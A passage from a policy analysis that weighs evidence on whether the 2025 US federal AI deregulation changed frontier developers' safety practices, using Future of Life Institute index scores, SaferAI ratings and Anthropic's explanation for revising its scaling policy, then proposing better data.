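| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Zhipu is the only Chinese company with a score from before the deregulation. From December 2024 to December 2025, the American average rose by 0.59 points and Zhipu's score rose by 0.01, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 0.58. Taken literally, this estimate means that the deregulation improved American developers' safety practices by about two grade steps, such as from C- to C+. The estimate is 0.97 if the comparison ends in July 2025 and 0.73 if it ends in July 2026.

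These numbers favor the policy's defenders, but they are too weak to rely on because the comparison group is a single company, Zhipu. Although its score rose less than that of any American company, a company picked at random from the six would have a one-in-six chance of being the one with the smallest rise. With one Chinese company and five American ones, this test cannot produce a stronger result.

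A synthetic control can't fix the comparison, because no weighted average of Chinese companies can match Anthropic's score of 2.13 in the first edition. That edition included only one Chinese company, which scored 1.11.

#### Changes in the criteria

The Future of Life Institute redesigned its AI Safety Index between the first two editions, just when the deregulation began. The 2024 edition had 42 indicators, including one on carbon offsets. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) had 33, including three on whistleblowing but none on carbon offsets. A company that changed nothing could therefore have received a different score.

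Companies also supplied more information. OpenAI declined to support the 2024 edition, which lowered its grade in one domain by one step and its overall score by about 0.05 points. In July 2025 the institute praised OpenAI for answering the survey thoroughly. OpenAI's score rose by 0.78 points between the two editions. Removing the penalty explains very little of that rise, but reviewers with better information may also have given higher grades in other domains. xAI's score fell by 0.52 points between the last two editions, and the 2026 edition was the first for which it did not return the survey.

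Some of the rise came from promises that companies had made under Biden. In 2024, before the deregulation, Meta signed an international commitment to publish a safety framework, but it had not done so when the first edition appeared. The deregulation did not stop Meta from publishing one later, and its grade for frameworks rose from an F to a D+. The higher grade added 0.16 to 0.22 points to its overall score, roughly half of its total rise in the first half of 2025.

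#### Changes in the reviewers

Only four people served on the panel for all four editions. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether newcomers graded more strictly than the people they replaced.

Between the last two editions, Anthropic's score fell from 2.67 to 2.66, OpenAI's from 2.31 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind's from 2.08 to 2.01. Two reviewers left the panel between these editions and one joined, which could easily account for all three declines. If seven reviewers each graded six domains, every company would receive 42 grades, and lowering one grade by one step, usually 0.3 points, would lower the company's overall score by about 0.007. Anthropic's decline is therefore equal to one or two such changes, OpenAI's to about four and Google DeepMind's to about ten. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so each grade has more weight and even fewer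 changes would produce these declines.

The 2026 reviewers also received a summary of the new laws in California, New York and Illinois. The institute told them not to treat it as a grading standard, but reading what the laws require could still have led them to expect more of companies.

Both editions also used evidence from after January 2025, so neither provides a baseline from before the deregulation. They show only that overall scores at the three leading companies barely changed between November 2025 and June 2026.

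Although their overall scores held steady, Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+ in risk assessment, the domain that covers tests for dangerous capabilities. Its six indicators stayed the same, so new criteria can't explain the drop, although new reviewers might. In current harms, where the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, Anthropic rose from a C+ to a B- and OpenAI from a C- to a C. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework also rose from a C+ to a B-, although the company had dropped its commitment to pause in the meantime. For catastrophic risk, the fall in risk assessment matters more than the overall score.

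#### Chinese companies as a comparison group

Chinese developers were changing their practices for domestic reasons. The *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that China requires companies to label AI-generated content and report incidents, and that reviewers commended some of the resulting practices. The institute had warned in July 2025 that its index rewards self-governance and public disclosure, which are less common in Chinese companies. For later editions, it gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation. At least part of the rise in Zhipu's score from 0.62 to 1.12 between July and December 2025 may therefore reflect better-informed reviewers.

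From December 2025 to July 2026, the average score of the three Chinese companies fell by 0.30 points and the American average fell by 0.08. This difference is weak evidence that California's law, which took effect between the two editions, held up American scores. Meta's gain and xAI's loss were both much larger than the change in the American average, so a comparison with different companies could have shown the opposite. Laws are also clearly not the only influence on these scores, since the French company Mistral, which entered the index in 2026, came last with 0.33 despite Europe's stricter rules.

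### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in its July 2025 ratings than in October 2024. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's score in the Future of Life Institute's index rose by 0.51 points and Google DeepMind's by 0.21. The two sources could therefore be used to support opposite views of the deregulation.

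The apparent decline in SaferAI's ratings is no better as evidence. The 2024 ratings drew on all the documents a company had published, including research papers and reports on individual models. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that the July 2025 ratings scored the frameworks against 65 criteria. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research, so it could have lost points just because SaferAI stopped counting that research.

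Later scores are easier to compare because SaferAI kept the 65 criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. None of the five had moved by more than two percentage points since July 2025. Totals in the Future of Life Institute's index were also steady, but again there is no comparable score from before the deregulation. Anthropic's rating predates its new policy of February 2026.

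SaferAI's reading of individual documents is more informative than its totals. It found that xAI's August 2025 framework dropped a commitment in the February version to have outsiders test its safeguards. The February version also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, while the August version said only that xAI "may" do so. SaferAI also found that Google DeepMind removed the names of the councils that review its safety decisions and added a provision that lets it justify releasing a model because it adds little risk beyond that of models competitors have already released.

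Critics of the deregulation predicted these changes, which are better evidence than a score moving by one or two points. But neither company explained them, and both pairs of documents date from after Trump took office. An earlier comparison is possible for OpenAI, whose original 2023 framework set up a dedicated effort to find new kinds of risk. SaferAI could not find an equivalent commitment in the April 2025 version. Weaker federal pressure could explain that, but so could OpenAI's wish for a shorter list of dangers it could measure.

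### Companies' own explanations

Researchers can also establish a cause by tracing a decision through documents and testimony. This works even with a single company, because it doesn't require a comparison group. A memo in which a company wrote that it canceled a test because the reporting rule was gone would be strong evidence, but no such memo is public.

Anthropic came closest when it replaced its commitment to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three causes:

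- tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold;
- the country had "an anti-regulatory political climate";
- one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone.

Anthropic wrote that federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. It also credited California, New York and the European Union with starting to require safety frameworks.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, discussed the reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day. He wrote that the change was mainly about fixing design flaws in the old policy and did not come from a sudden realization that regulation was unlikely, which he considered old news. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, highlights another of Anthropic's reasons, that some commitments make sense only if other companies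 match them.

The three explanations are compatible, and the timing doesn't show which mattered most. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so that effort began near the start of the deregulation. But Karnofsky had also joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on this policy, so the push might have begun then no matter who was president.

Anthropic would probably not have kept its commitment even if Biden's order had survived. The order required only reports, and it would not have made the tests any clearer. A federal law that bound every developer might have changed the decision, but the deregulation did not repeal such a law. The political climate that Anthropic described also included Congress's inaction, which began long before Trump's second term. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place, so the immediate effect on risk was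 probably small.

Companies' explanations also warrant some suspicion. Blaming politics is more comfortable than admitting to commercial pressure, and a company that wants regulation has a reason to say that the lack of it does harm. Other companies give no explanation, as when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks, which leaves researchers no stated reason to trace. A collection of public statements would therefore mostly describe the companies that choose to explain themselves.

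### Acting without proof

Critics of the deregulation can answer that officials don't need to prove its effects before replacing it. Governments routinely act on probabilities, and proof might come only after a catastrophe. Suppose a reporting rule costs $10 million a year and, if it works, lowers the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, a reduction worth $100 million a year. The rule would be worth having if officials were more than 10% confident that it worked.

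This is a good reply to anyone who treats the lack of attribution as a reason to do nothing, but the calculation assumes that the rule can only help. If there is a 10% chance that the rule works and a 10% chance that it does equal harm, for example by delaying tools that defend against hackers, the expected benefit and harm cancel and only the cost of the rule remains. Defenders of the deregulation can use the same calculation to argue for lighter rules, based on a small chance that they preserve a valuable lead over China. Officials can act without proof, but they need some evidence about which effect is more likely.

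A badly chosen safety requirement can also do harm. Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment that is burdensome and brings only modest benefits can pull safety staff away from more important work, and that people then comply with its wording while ignoring its purpose. Karnofsky worked for Anthropic, which had just loosened its own commitments, so self-interest may have influenced the argument. Still, Anthropic's old policy provides an example, since Karnofsky suspects it led the company to concentrate on protecting model weights and neglect ordinary security measures that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

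The reply also answers a different question, which is whether the government should require testing in 2027. That depends on what such a rule would do from then on, but whether the 2025 deregulation raised catastrophic risk depends on what happened after January 2025. A person could reasonably support new rules without knowing whether the old ones made any difference.

### Data that would help

The easiest improvement would be to regrade the old evidence. The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence sheets its reviewers use, so one panel could grade the companies in all four editions against the same criteria. The institute could also release each reviewer's grades without names, which would let outsiders calculate how much the scores vary by chance. Regrading would help researchers learn whether practices had changed, although reviewers would still recognize the year from the names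 of the models. The new scores would not separate the effects of deregulation from those of competition or European rules.

An interrupted time series needs regular figures from before the policy. If developers used shared definitions to publish quarterly data on safety staff, computing and outside tests going back to January 2023, researchers would have eight measurements from before Trump took office in January 2025. The companies would have to publish the figures even when they looked bad.

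The most valuable documents would date from November 2024 to March 2025, when companies were first adjusting to the election. Budgets and internal messages from those months are more reliable than interviews conducted now, because the people who wrote them did not know how the argument over the deregulation would develop. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might make some of them public. Developers could also attach a list of changes, with reasons, to every new version of a safety framework. If a company wrote that it had dropped a test because the government no longer wanted the results, that would be stronger evidence that deregulation caused the change than any movement in an index.

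State laws offer something closer to an experiment because they take effect at different times, California's in 2026 and those of New York and Illinois in 2027. The same large developers come under all three laws, so a researcher would have to compare duties that start at different times rather than separate groups of companies. For example, a researcher could check whether audits become more common when Illinois starts to require them, while practices that no state regulates, such as how many days outside testers get with a model, stay the same. A general increase in concern about safety should affect both, whereas the law should mainly increase audits.

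The $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York laws could provide another comparison. If companies just above it published much better frameworks than companies just below it, the laws would be a likely reason. But few frontier developers have revenue close to the threshold, and a company that expects to cross it soon may comply early.

Developers' responses to state laws would show the effect of adding rules, which could differ from the effect of removing them. A developer that has trained staff and built a reporting system may keep both after the duty ends, whereas a developer that never had them must create them. Even so, if developers barely responded to binding state duties backed by fines, it would be unlikely that losing a federal reporting duty with no specified penalties had changed their behavior much. A strong response would make the critics' account more plausible.
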